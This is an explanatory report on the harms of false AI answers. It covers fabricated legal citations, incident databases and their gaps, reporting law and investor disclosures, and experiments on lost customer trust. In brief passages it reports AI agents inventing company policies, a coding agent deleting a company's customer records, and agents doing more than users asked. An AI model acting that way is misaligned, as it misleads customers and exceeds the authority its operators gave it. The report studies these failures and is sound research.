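The best-known court case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline. In 2023 P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers in such courts argue largely from earlier decisions, so citing an invented decision is in effect citing an invented law. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that appeals courts have begun quoting a line from Castel's ruling, "a fake opinion is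 not 'existing law'", to other lawyers.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem. His database held about 120 cases in May 2025, 712 in December, 1,545 in early June 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. By 23 November it had reached 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

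Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, though more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The proportions seem fairly steady. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined the American cases up to October 2025 and found 160 involving self-represented people and 114 (42%) involving lawyers or their staff.

Of the law firms in Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, 90% were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. This doesn't prove that small firms make more such errors, because small practices dominate the American legal profession. Lawyers at small firms may also have fewer colleagues to catch a mistake before it reaches a judge, but the sample also includes two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

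Penalties vary widely. In late January 2026, the 50 most recent decisions in Charlotin's list included 21 warnings and 9 decisions with no listed outcome. A Florida court imposed the largest sum on the list, ordering a lawyer to pay $7,000 in costs and to speak to bar associations or law students about the experience. Another court fined a self-represented litigant $500. Courts also referred lawyers to their professional bodies, struck out filings, and in one case revoked a lawyer's permission to appear.

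Some penalties went beyond fines. A Tel Aviv court dismissed a claim after a lawyer cited a fabricated case, so the lawyer's mistake may have harmed the client. In Texas, a judge recommended permanently dismissing a self-represented person's case. Courts were more lenient with most people who had no lawyer, giving warnings to 16 of the 28 on the list, compared with 5 of the 21 lawyers.

Penalties don't reflect the burden that invented citations place on other people. Pfefferkorn points out that opposing lawyers waste time searching for nonexistent cases, and that judges have to keep those cases out of their own opinions. Lawyers could once assume that the cases their opponents cited existed. Having to check every time is extra work caused by lost trust, and it affects careful lawyers as well as careless ones.

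### What the database can show

Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. It omits false citations that nobody notices and those that an opponent catches but the judge never mentions. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get.

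The number of recorded cases therefore depends on four things:

recorded cases = false filings × share that someone notices × share of those that a court writes about × share of those that Charlotin finds

The growth in Charlotin's count from 120 cases to 2,334 could come from more errors, more checking or both. Part of it is accumulation, since a running total can hardly go down. To see the effect of checking, suppose 1,000 filings in a quarter contain false citations, and courts notice and write about 10% of them. If Charlotin finds every decision, he records 100 cases. If courts then check more carefully and catch 20%, he records 200, even though lawyers and litigants have made no more errors.

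Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for most of the decline, and he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

The fall is probably not due to less checking, because checking has become easier. The non-profit Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, offers a free tool that checks whether a cited case exists. But the recent figures are probably too low, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. In late January, his database held 912 cases, at least 50 of them from that month, so at most 862 were from before 2026. It now holds 944 from before 2026, so he has added at least 80 older decisions since then. He will probably add some to the latest quarters too.

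Errors may also be shifting to kinds that courts are less likely to notice. Of the 50 decisions on the January list, 47 involved at least one fabricated item, which a quick search exposes. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, conceded points unnecessarily or dropped a client's good arguments. A judge would have to read the cited cases, or know the client's position, to notice these errors. The fall in recorded cases is decent evidence that models now invent fewer cases, but weak evidence that AI-assisted briefs have become reliable.

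The tool involved is often unclear. Charlotin named one in only 3 of the 50 January entries and listed AI use as "implied" in most of the others. In Pfefferkorn's sample, the tool was identified in 34 of 114 cases, and about half of those involved ChatGPT. Since ChatGPT is very widely used, this does not show that it was less accurate than its rivals.

### The tool or the person who signed

In these cases, a false reference did harm only after a tool produced it and a person passed it on. Preventing either failure would have prevented the harm, so there is no sensible way to assign, say, 60% of the harm to the tool. It is more useful to ask how easily each side could have avoided the error.

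A lawyer who cites a nonexistent case could usually have caught the error easily, because looking up a case is quick and free. The lawyer is also responsible for every word of a signed brief, so failed review deserves most of the blame. The same is true of a large consultancy. A KPMG spokesperson told Going Concern, an accounting news site, that the firm expects its staff to "validate content and verify independent sources". KPMG had the right rule and presumably enough staff to follow it, but it still published the report with 40 wrong titles.

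Checking whether a real source supports a claim takes much longer, because someone has to read the source. For KPMG's 45 references, that might have taken a day or two of work, which could cancel out much of the time the AI tool saved. Firms therefore have a reason to skip this step, and the reason is stronger when a tool speeds up writing but not checking.

An AI tool contributes more to these errors when its seller has overstated its accuracy. Pfefferkorn cites research by her Stanford colleagues that found high levels of hallucination in legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, despite industry claims that such tools avoid or eliminate it. Those findings concern older products, but many lawyers in her sample had not understood that AI tools could produce inaccurate results, and a person without legal training has even less reason to suspect a convincing citation.

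Courts are sometimes lenient toward people who relied on a reputable source. In a case against Google, a declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin decision that had come from Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service. The court found the error inadvertent and refused to impose sanctions. The tribunal in the Air Canada case reasoned similarly when it saw no reason for a passenger to doubt one part of the airline's website. Unlike a passenger, however, a lawyer normally has a duty to check.

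More accurate tools could make review worse. If a tool gets 99 of every 100 references right, a reviewer who has checked dozens without finding a mistake is likely to stop checking and miss the error. An agent that sends its own messages may have no reviewer. Cursor's support bot emailed customers about a device limit that did not exist, and no employee had to sign the message first.

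## How completely are these harms recorded?

The Air Canada case is public because Jake Moffatt turned down a $200 coupon and went to a tribunal. If Moffatt had taken the coupon, probably only Moffatt and the airline would have known about the chatbot's answer. Nobody has counted the customers who settle such disputes quietly, and other customers never find out that an answer was false. No regulator collects these cases in general, so researchers mostly rely on three public databases, all of which depend on press reports.

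### Three databases, one source

The AI Incident Database is a non-profit project that opened in November 2020 and held 1,505 records in June 2026. People submit cases, and editors decide what to publish. Each entry gathers the reports about one event, such as the three articles on Cursor's device rule. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository is also curated by hand and held 2,249 records in June 2026. Each entry summarises a case and links to the media reports behind it.

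The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead clusters news reports that appear to describe the same event, which makes it larger but less selective. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the three databases after removing OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. Merging duplicates left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, with 6,129 from the OECD monitor and 2,872 from the two hand-curated databases.

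Combining three databases helps less than it seems to, because they all draw on news reports. A false answer usually gets into any of them only if the customer realises it was false and complains in public, and a reporter then decides to cover it. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database over-represents incidents that grab attention or fit a current debate. Allmendinger and colleagues add that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. An invented policy at a regional water company would probably go unreported, even though the same mistake at a fashionable software startup would make the news.

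The entries also vary in scope. According to Hoffmann, an entry may describe a single harm or a press account that covers several related ones. A chatbot that misleads one passenger and a city chatbot that gives illegal advice for two years can each count as one incident.

Entries also arrive late. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date in the database, the database date was a median of 117 days later, and for a quarter of them the gap was more than 485 days. Counts for the most recent months will therefore tend to be too low.

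### What the law makes companies report

Breaches are better recorded because many companies are legally required to report them. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation must notify its data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected as well. Every US state also has a law that generally requires companies to notify residents whose personal information was exposed. Some state attorneys general publish these notices.

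Companies have no general duty to report false answers from their AI agents. An airline whose chatbot misstates a refund rule must pay any compensation a tribunal orders, but it does not have to tell a regulator or look for other customers who got the same answer.

However, the legal duty to report covers some errors and excludes some attacks. The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes a security failure that leads to accidental destruction or loss of personal data. If a coding agent wipes a company's customer records, as happened at PocketOS, the company may have to notify the authority even though there was no intruder. But Article 33 does not apply to an intrusion that affects no personal data. If OpenAI's review of the Medicare incident is right, a similar intrusion in Europe might not have required a notice under that article. Breach records are also incomplete, since a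 company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, but a company that knows about one usually has a reason to report it.

The EU's AI Act does create a reporting duty for AI incidents, and the question is whether a false answer could ever trigger it. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
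- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Most of the cases described so far would not qualify. Moffatt's $650 loss was too small to be serious harm to property, and Cursor's invented policy led customers to cancel a subscription they liked. The list does not include lost trust or damage to a company's reputation. The clause on fundamental rights could cover some cases. For example, if a chatbot in Europe told landlords they could turn away tenants of a certain ethnicity, and a landlord did so, the chatbot could have indirectly led to an infringement of EU equality law. A false accusation against a named person might also qualify, because data protection law requires personal data to be accurate.

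Even then, the main reporting duty, in Article 73, applies only to providers of high-risk systems. The Act applies that label only to AI in certain regulated products and to listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. An ordinary customer service bot is not on the list. Providers normally have 15 days to report, and less time in the most serious cases.

The Act originally set this duty to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. A delay would also affect incident reporting, because providers not yet subject to those rules would have little to report under Article 73. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but it too would rarely cover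 an invented refund policy.

These reports would not fill the public databases in any case because, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, providers send them to the authorities and not to the public.

### Estimating what the databases missed

The study of agent failures by Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gives some idea of how much the two hand-curated databases leave out. The researchers searched all 3,754 records in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC as of 17 June 2026 for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and "agent" or "bot" in the title. This produced 979 records, or 950 after removing duplicates. They then read the sources behind each one and excluded 255, mostly because the system was not really an agent, which left 695 incidents.

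They coded 453 of the 695 incidents as low autonomy, so roughly two thirds of the "agent" incidents are closer to chatbot cases.

None of their 12 failure modes is simply "false statement", but four of them cover much of the ground:

| Failure mode | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear provenance: people can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 184 | 40 | ChatGPT invented Guardian articles and credited them to real reporters |
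| Failure goes undetected: nobody notices an error before it affects others | 152 | 114 | 38 | Deloitte's report for the Australian government |
| Unclear agent role: people don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 88 | 63 | 25 | Cursor's support bot "Sam" |
| No effective repair: nobody can undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 | Microsoft Copilot repeated false accusations against a German journalist days after their removal |

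One incident can belong to several modes, so adding these numbers together could count it more than once. Not every incident in the table involves a falsehood. For example, the unclear provenance mode includes a lawsuit alleging that GitHub's coding assistant reproduced other people's code without attribution, and that code may have worked correctly. The most common mode, with 261 incidents, is an agent doing more than the user asked.

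Wang and colleagues also checked how far the two databases overlap. AIAAIC had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the AI Incident Database had 16. Only six appeared in both, which leaves 30 different incidents (20 + 16 − 6). The researchers concluded that neither database alone would have been enough, but they did not make the estimate that follows.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If few of the second batch have marks, the lake must hold many more fish than anyone has caught. This is called capture-recapture, and its simplest formula is:

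estimated total = first catch × second catch ÷ number caught both times

AIAAIC held 20 agent incidents and the AI Incident Database held 16, with 6 appearing in both. AIAAIC therefore included 37.5% of the incidents that the AI Incident Database had found. If it was equally good at finding all the others, there were about 53 agent incidents in total (20 × 16 ÷ 6). The two databases together held 30, so on this estimate they missed about 23.

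The estimate is very rough because the databases shared only six incidents. It would have been 80 if they had shared four, and about 36 if they had shared nine.

Shared reliance on the press is a bigger problem than small numbers. The formula assumes that being in one database makes an incident no more likely to be in the other, but press coverage makes an incident more likely to appear in both. Suppose 100 incidents happen and newspapers report 40. Each database records 20 of those 40 at random, and 10 appear in both. The formula gives 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40, which leaves out the 60 unreported incidents because neither database could have recorded them. If both databases also favour the biggest stories, they might share 15 incidents instead of 10, and the estimate would fall to about 27.

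The estimate of 53 could also be too high, because databases title the same event differently. AIAAIC files the Replit deletion under "AI coding assistant deletes company database", so a search for "agent" in its titles misses it. If the six shared incidents are only those with "agent" in both titles, the true overlap was larger and the estimate should be lower. But mismatched titles can hide only incidents that at least one database already has, whereas the press may ignore any number of false answers. So 53 is probably still too low as an estimate of what happened, and it doesn't cover incidents of other kinds.

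### What companies tell their investors

Companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) might be a better source on agent errors than the press. Companies know about more of their own errors than any newspaper does, and companies listed in the United States must describe in these filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They can be liable for misleading statements.

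Allmendinger and colleagues tested this by comparing the 9,001 incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used AI models to sort the incidents and the filings' passages about AI risk into 24 types, such as privacy, discrimination and false or misleading information, and checked samples against a human coder's labels. An incident counted as disclosed if the company's filings mentioned that type of risk, even if they didn't mention the incident itself.

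The sample excludes most incidents, because 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI, which is not in the sample, had more incidents than any listed company except Google's parent, Alphabet. For 1,901 incidents, there were filings from before and after to compare. In half of these (950), the company did not mention the type of risk either before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

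Incidents of false or misleading information were disclosed more often than average. They belong to a group of risk types for which 30% to 42% of incidents went undisclosed, compared with 55% to 64% for a middle group that includes privacy and discrimination. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies include risks in their filings when those risks could cost them money. Inaccurate output makes a product worse and can lead to lawsuits, so investors care about it. Pollution of the information environment as a whole harms everyone a little but gives no one in particular a claim, and all 65 incidents of that type went undisclosed.

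That explanation is plausible, but part of the result probably arises because inaccuracy is very easy to mention. Alphabet's annual report for 2023 includes "inaccuracies" in a list of possible problems with its AI, and the study counts that word as disclosure for later incidents in which an Alphabet product misleads somebody. Similarly, it matches an incident of Bing Chat hallucinating to Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed". When the researchers had two AI models reread 94 matched incidents, the models agreed that nearly all the passages described the right kind of harm, but one model classed 43 as general statements about the company's AI or statements about a different system. Only 5 of Alphabet's 27 incidents had a specific match.

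The result also reflects companies that build AI more than those that only use it. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they provided the system, but in only 24% where they just deployed it, as an airline or car dealership does with a support bot.

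Filings often describe only the harm to the company. In October 2023 Snap, which runs Snapchat, warned that if its AI products produced misleading or inaccurate output, "our reputation and user engagement may be harmed". That sentence does not mention users who believed the output. Investors read filings to learn what could reduce the value of their shares, so a customer's loss matters to them once it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or lost business.

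Allmendinger and colleagues found this pattern mainly in disclosed incidents where an AI system failed at its task or behaved unsafely. The relevant passages named only the company as harmed in 245 of 383 such incidents (64%), compared with 85 of 530 (16%) in a group of five other areas that includes misinformation. Snap's wording is therefore a clear example of the pattern, but it doesn't show that most warnings about false information are written that way.

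Companies listed in the UK also rarely disclose AI harms in their annual reports. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports, mostly from 2020 to 2025, from 1,362 of these companies. By 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% contained anything about that risk that the study classed as substantive. Seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed a harm that AI had caused.

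Filings do show what companies say they worry about. *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, The Conference Board's summary of filings available by August 2025, reports that 38% of S&P 500 companies cited a reputational risk from AI and 20% cited a cybersecurity risk. These categories overlap, so the gap may not mean that big companies worry more about reputation than security. The reputational category includes 24 companies worried about mishandled personal data, which may well mean a breach, and another 45 worried about disappointing AI projects. The concern closest to the cases described here is mistakes by consumer-facing AI, which 42 companies mentioned, about 8% of the index. Fortune (2025) noted that hallucinations also came up but didn't give a number.

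When surveyed, executives put the risks in a different order from the filings. *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (The Conference Board, 2026) reports a survey of 130 executives in which 58% named cybersecurity and data breaches among the AI risks most significant to their company. The next most common answers were privacy, problems with operations and implementation, and legal liability. The two results are compatible, though neither counts actual incidents. Lawyers can easily add any risk they think worth mentioning to a filing, whereas a survey question about the most significant risks forces some sort of ranking.

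Companies do not seem to disclose new AI risks in response to their own mistakes. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk. Only 6% of these came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Most of them (94%) came in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT had drawn boards' attention to AI. An increase in disclosures is therefore poor evidence that errors are becoming more common.

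### Kinds of failure, but not rates

The databases are a much better guide to the kinds of failure that occur than to the number of incidents. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records their search had not picked up, and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the same share holds for the rest, the search missed about 230 incidents, a third as many as the 695 it found. But each of the 23 fitted one of the 12 existing failure modes. A search can therefore miss a large share of the incidents and still find all the common kinds, although this test can't reveal a kind that the press never covers.

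Wang and colleagues say that their counts describe the documented record, not how common each kind of harm is. They list 224 incidents of unclear provenance and 42 without effective repair, but this doesn't show that the first kind is five times as common, because a newspaper is likely to report on an AI that invents an article and attributes it to that newspaper. Deliberate misuse makes up 43% of incidents in the larger collection that Allmendinger and colleagues assembled. Deepfake scams are more newsworthy than wrong answers about baggage fees, so that percentage doesn't show how often people misuse AI compared with how often AI makes mistakes.

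Comparisons between breaches and false answers are even less reliable. Suppose a company suffers ten breaches of personal data and its chatbot gives ten thousand false answers. Most of the breaches may become public because the law requires disclosure, while perhaps one of the false answers is reported in a newspaper. The recorded totals would then wrongly suggest that breaches were more frequent.

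Calculating an error rate also requires knowing the total number of answers given. If a support bot answers a million questions a year and one false answer makes the news, the public record is the same whether the bot was wrong ten times or fifty thousand times. The deployer could estimate the rate by checking a random sample of its chat logs, much as courts and researchers check citations, but no law requires it to do so or to publish the results.

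## How much trust do customers lose after a false answer?

Experiments suggest that people who learn that an AI tool gave a false answer trust it less, and that some of the distrust spreads to other organisations' AI systems. It is much less clear how many customers leave, because most of the research measures opinions and intentions. A company can estimate its bot's error rate from chat logs, but not how many customers trust it less afterwards.

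### Three ways to measure lost trust

In a scenario experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of the same story. One group might read that a shopping assistant described a pair of headphones correctly, and another that it invented a feature. Participants then rate the assistant or the company, often on a scale from 1 to 7. Because the groups are random, a clear difference between their average ratings is good evidence that the false answer caused it. But participants usually have no money at stake, and they often learn about the error from the researchers, whereas many real customers never notice one.

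Companies can also observe behaviour, such as cancellations and repeat purchases. These records don't show why customers acted as they did, which is the problem with the Cursor cancellations. Customers can also lose trust without changing their behaviour. A passenger who no longer believes an airline's chatbot may keep flying with the airline because it has the only direct route.

Surveys can reach people who have received a false answer in real life. However, they usually have no comparison group, and people may misremember what happened or wrongly predict what they will do next. Small changes in question wording can also greatly change the results.

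### A shopping assistant that got it wrong

In August 2026, Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest and two colleagues published a study of AI shopping assistants in the *Journal of Theoretical and Applied Electronic Commerce Research*. They first interviewed 25 consumers in 15 European countries who had come across incorrect AI output while shopping online, according to *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026). They then gave 590 English-speaking consumers from the same countries a short scenario in which an assistant made either an accurate or a hallucinated product recommendation. Some participants also saw a notice about the system.

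Participants who read the false recommendation gave an average score of 4.48 for "expectation violation", the sense that the service had fallen short of what they expected, compared with 2.18 for the accurate recommendation. This large difference mostly confirms that people mind being given wrong information, and it doesn't measure how much trust participants lost.

Participants who felt more let down were more sceptical, rated the AI as less competent and adjusted their trust more. Those who adjusted their trust more were less inclined to use the assistant again or buy the product, and more likely to criticise the assistant to others. Once the researchers accounted for this adjustment, the false answer had no significant further effect on these intentions. The false answer therefore seems to discourage shoppers mainly by making them doubt the assistant.

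That conclusion is weaker than the result on expectations because the study randomized who read a false answer but not who lost trust. Someone who already disliked AI might report both low trust and little interest in buying, even if neither caused the other. The participants were also online volunteers, and none of them bought anything.

The project's ethics approval, Corvinus University of Budapest's *Declaration* (2026), gives a project title that includes the phrase "trust recalibration", a reminder that some of the loss of trust may be justified.

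Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez (2026), in *AI Hallucinations in Tourism*, asked 1,004 students at a Spanish university to imagine planning three days in Barcelona and showed them adapted screenshots of ChatGPT's advice. About half also read a note pointing out mistakes, including a recommended restaurant that didn't exist. Those who read the note rated ChatGPT's accuracy at 3.93 out of 7, compared with 4.53 among the others. Here too, the errors lowered trust, and students with less trust were much less willing to follow the itinerary.

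The errors had little overall effect on willingness to follow the itinerary. They had no significant direct effect, and adding up the effects the paper quantifies implies a total fall of about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. One possible reason is that a traveller can skip the imaginary restaurant and still use the rest of the plan, whereas a customer given a false answer about a refund can't use any of it.

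In a second experiment, with 241 students, the researchers also described what happened to someone who followed the advice. Willingness to follow it averaged 4.94 after a good outcome and 3.33 after a bad one. This 1.6-point gap is many times larger than the effect of the errors in the first experiment. Rejón-Guardia and colleagues also report that errors and bad outcomes made each other's effects worse, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.183), because differences that large would arise by chance fairly often.

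### Do people blame a company less for a machine's mistake?

A customer might forgive a machine's mistake more easily than an employee's, since a machine can't be lazy or dishonest. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that people often do judge a company less harshly when an algorithm made the error. In one experiment, 403 people read about an investment company. Some read that it had lost customers' money through an error by either an algorithm or a financial manager, and others read about no error at all. Higher ratings mean a better opinion of the company:

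| | No error | Error | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 5.55 | 4.55 | 1.00 |
| Person | 5.31 | 3.63 | 1.68 |

The algorithm's error still did considerable damage, about 60% as much as the manager's.

Participants showed the same leniency when they could give away some of their own money. In another experiment, 157 people read that an electronics retailer had run a charity campaign with an offensive headline about Covid-19. They could then donate up to 150 cents of their pay through the retailer. They gave an average of 20.7 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 7.8 cents if managers had. In a third experiment, participants volunteered more pieces of careers advice to a website after an algorithm's error (3.19) than after an employee's (2.49). This last result calls for caution because the paper's overall average of 2.52 fits those two figures only if nearly everyone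 was in the employee group.

Srinivasan and Abi argue that people hold an algorithm less responsible for an error because they see it as less able to intend and choose its actions. They therefore expected people to be less lenient when the algorithm or its task seemed more human. The table shows average ratings of the company or university after an error in five of their experiments.

| Scenario | Algorithm's error | Person's error |
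|---|---|---|
| Investment losses, algorithm without a name | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| Investment losses, algorithm called "Charles" | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Offensive tweets, ordinary algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| Offensive tweets, machine learning algorithm | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| Bad clothing choices, stylist works from a form | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| Bad clothing choices, stylist interacts with the customer | 3.41 | 3.48 |
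| University admissions, error with test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| University admissions, error in judging personality | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Car recall, company promises more technological supervision | 4.71 | 4.15 |
| Car recall, company promises more human supervision | 4.13 | 4.63 |

A human name, machine learning and interaction with the customer each removed the advantage without clearly reversing it. (The table repeats the rating for a person's error in the first two scenarios because it wouldn't make sense to compare a person with one named "Charles" or one who uses machine learning.) Two conditions did reverse it. People judged the university more harshly when an algorithm had misjudged applicants' personalities than when employees had, and they judged the car company more harshly for an algorithm's error if the company promised more human supervision.

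The explanation for the ratings is less certain than the ratings themselves. Participants thought "Charles" was hardly more human than the unnamed algorithm (4.26 against 4.15), yet they rated the company half a point lower when its algorithm had that name. Something else may have bothered them. For example, they may have found it insulting or silly for an investment company to give its software a first name.

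These results give a company with a customer service bot little reason to expect leniency. Cursor's "Sam" had a human name, used machine learning and wrote to customers individually. Srinivasan and Abi didn't test all three features together, but any one of them was enough to remove the leniency in their experiments.

### Suspicion of other organisations' AI

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) asked what people conclude about other AI systems after one fails. They ran 13 experiments, nearly all about government services, with 3,724 participants in total. In the first, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision to cut her hours, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations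 in Kentucky.

The average was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. If you picked one participant at random from each group, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. The gap was similar among people with a background in computing or technology, so ignorance of how the systems work probably doesn't explain it.

Longoni and colleagues think people see algorithms as much more similar to one another than humans are. In another experiment, participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 and that of people at 4.46. When the researchers told participants that different states' algorithms had little in common, expectations of failure fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the figure for a person.

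In most of these experiments, every participant read about a failure. Some may already have expected algorithms to make more mistakes before they read the story. The researchers partly addressed this by telling some participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong on average, and the gap remained. The experiment on similarity also supports their explanation. But the results show that expectations differed after a failure more clearly than they show how much the failure changed them.

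The same caution applies to the effect on trust. In one experiment, participants read about a police department that failed in its work to prevent child abuse, then rated their trust in another department. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 when both departments used an algorithm and 4.02 when both used a person. The gap is large, but many people would presumably prefer a person for such work even if they had never heard of a failure.

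These findings are compatible with Srinivasan and Abi's because, as Longoni and colleagues point out, the two papers measured different judgments. Srinivasan and Abi asked what people thought of the company that made the mistake, and found that they judged it less harshly when an algorithm was at fault. Longoni and colleagues asked what people expected from a different system, and found that they trusted it less after an algorithm's error. Suppose an airline's chatbot gives a passenger the wrong baggage allowance. The passenger may be less angry with the airline than if an employee had made the mistake, yet more doubtful about a hotel's chatbot. Both reactions can make sense, because the two chatbots may share the same flaw, whereas an employee's mistake is little reason to doubt the staff at another company.

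Another experiment compared how much a failure by one algorithm, person or brand led people to expect failure from another. They rated the likelihood of failure at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. A careful company may therefore suffer for a careless one's mistake because both use AI, and the careless company doesn't bear all the harm it causes. Longoni and colleagues expect the pattern to apply to customer service chatbots, but they didn't test them.

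Both sets of experiments predate ChatGPT, and people's views of AI may have changed since. Longoni and colleagues thought it might be unfair to judge one government algorithm by another, because different contractors built them. Many company chatbots now run on models from the same few providers, so distrusting one company's chatbot after another's error may be more reasonable than it was then.

### Apologies, labels and human help

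The people interviewed for the shopping study generally found apologies and broad explanations less useful than changes that would prevent another false answer. This fits the Who Gives A Crap case, in which the AI agent apologised for "unclear messaging" while confirming the wrong price. But the study included only 25 people and, as Nordqvist points out, had no controlled comparison of different repairs, so it can't show how much trust a correction or an apology restores.

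An apology may also backfire if an AI system wrote it. *When customers know it's AI*, a paper on how companies respond to service failures, argues that the more human an AI system sounds, the more customers hold it to human standards, especially when they are upset. If they later discover that a moving apology came from a machine, they may feel deceived. A plain correction would carry less of this risk because it doesn't express remorse.

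Labelling the bot as AI addresses the deception but not the false answer. In the shopping study, participants who saw the system as more transparent tended to react differently to the error. However, they rated its transparency after reading the scenario, so those who were less annoyed may have given more generous ratings. The notice itself, which was randomly assigned, did not significantly reduce participants' sense of being let down.

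Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious.

It is less clear whether a label changes whom customers blame. Srinivasan and Abi's results suggest it might make little difference for a chatty bot with a human name, since people judged companies about equally for errors by "Charles" and by a human manager. But their participants knew from the start who had made the mistake. Cursor's customers learned afterwards that Sam was a bot, and some were angry about that as well as the invented policy.

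The evidence on human help seems contradictory. In the car recall experiment, the company was rated 4.13 when it promised more human supervision after an algorithm's error, and 4.71 when it promised more technology. In an earlier experiment with the same recall and no promise, the rating was 4.59. The promise of human supervision therefore seems to have lowered the rating, although the two experiments had different participants. Srinivasan and Abi advise companies not to publicise such supervision after an algorithm's error.

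Longoni and colleagues, however, found that human oversight helped. Participants who had read about one state's faulty algorithm expected fewer mistakes from another state's if a person there would make the final decision (4.30, against 5.39 without one). These findings are also compatible, since people may believe that human checks prevent errors and still think worse of a company that adds them only after something has gone wrong. Neither experiment tested a handover, in which a bot that has given a false answer passes the customer to an employee.

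### Customers who actually leave

Surveys offer little evidence about whether customers leave after a false answer. Ochatbot, a chatbot vendor, cites a Forbes Advisor figure that 76% of consumers fear AI misinformation on business websites, but people can have that fear without ever having received a false answer or stopped buying because of one.

In a survey reported by FashionUnited, 5% of shoppers checked AI-generated information on the brand's own website, while 28% relied on search engines, 17% on friends and family, and 17% on their own experience. The 5% figure alone therefore understates how much shoppers check. Among those aged 18 to 27, 64% bought on AI recommendations without checking further. None of these figures measures what shoppers do after catching an error.

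There is little field evidence. A research abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Users drew strong conclusions from how closely its answers resembled what a person might say, even when the answers were equally uninformative. In related laboratory experiments, people read too much into an AI's failures at tasks that humans find easy. A bot that gets a simple refund question wrong may therefore lose more trust than its overall accuracy justifies. These findings help explain how distrust starts, but they don't show how many customers leave because of it.

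Companies have better data, but they may not know which customers left because of a false answer. According to a vendor's article in Retail Customer Experience, retailers rarely trace a lost customer to a particular AI interaction. They could estimate the loss better by checking a sample of chats for false answers and then tracking whether the customers who received them leave.

Suppose a company compares 1,000 customers who got a false answer about a subscription rule with 1,000 who asked the same question and got the right answer. Within three months, 80 people in the first group cancel and 50 in the second. The false answer then seems to account for 30 cancellations. Even with groups this large, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 8 to 52.

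The choice of comparison matters just as much. If only 2% of all customers cancel in the same period, the company might expect 20 cancellations from 1,000 people and attribute the other 60 to the false answer. That would double the estimate, because people who contact support often already have a problem and are more likely to leave whatever the bot tells them. The comparison would also miss anyone who heard about the mistake secondhand, which is how most people who believed Cursor's invented rule learned of it.

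## How do investors and insurers price false answers and breaches?

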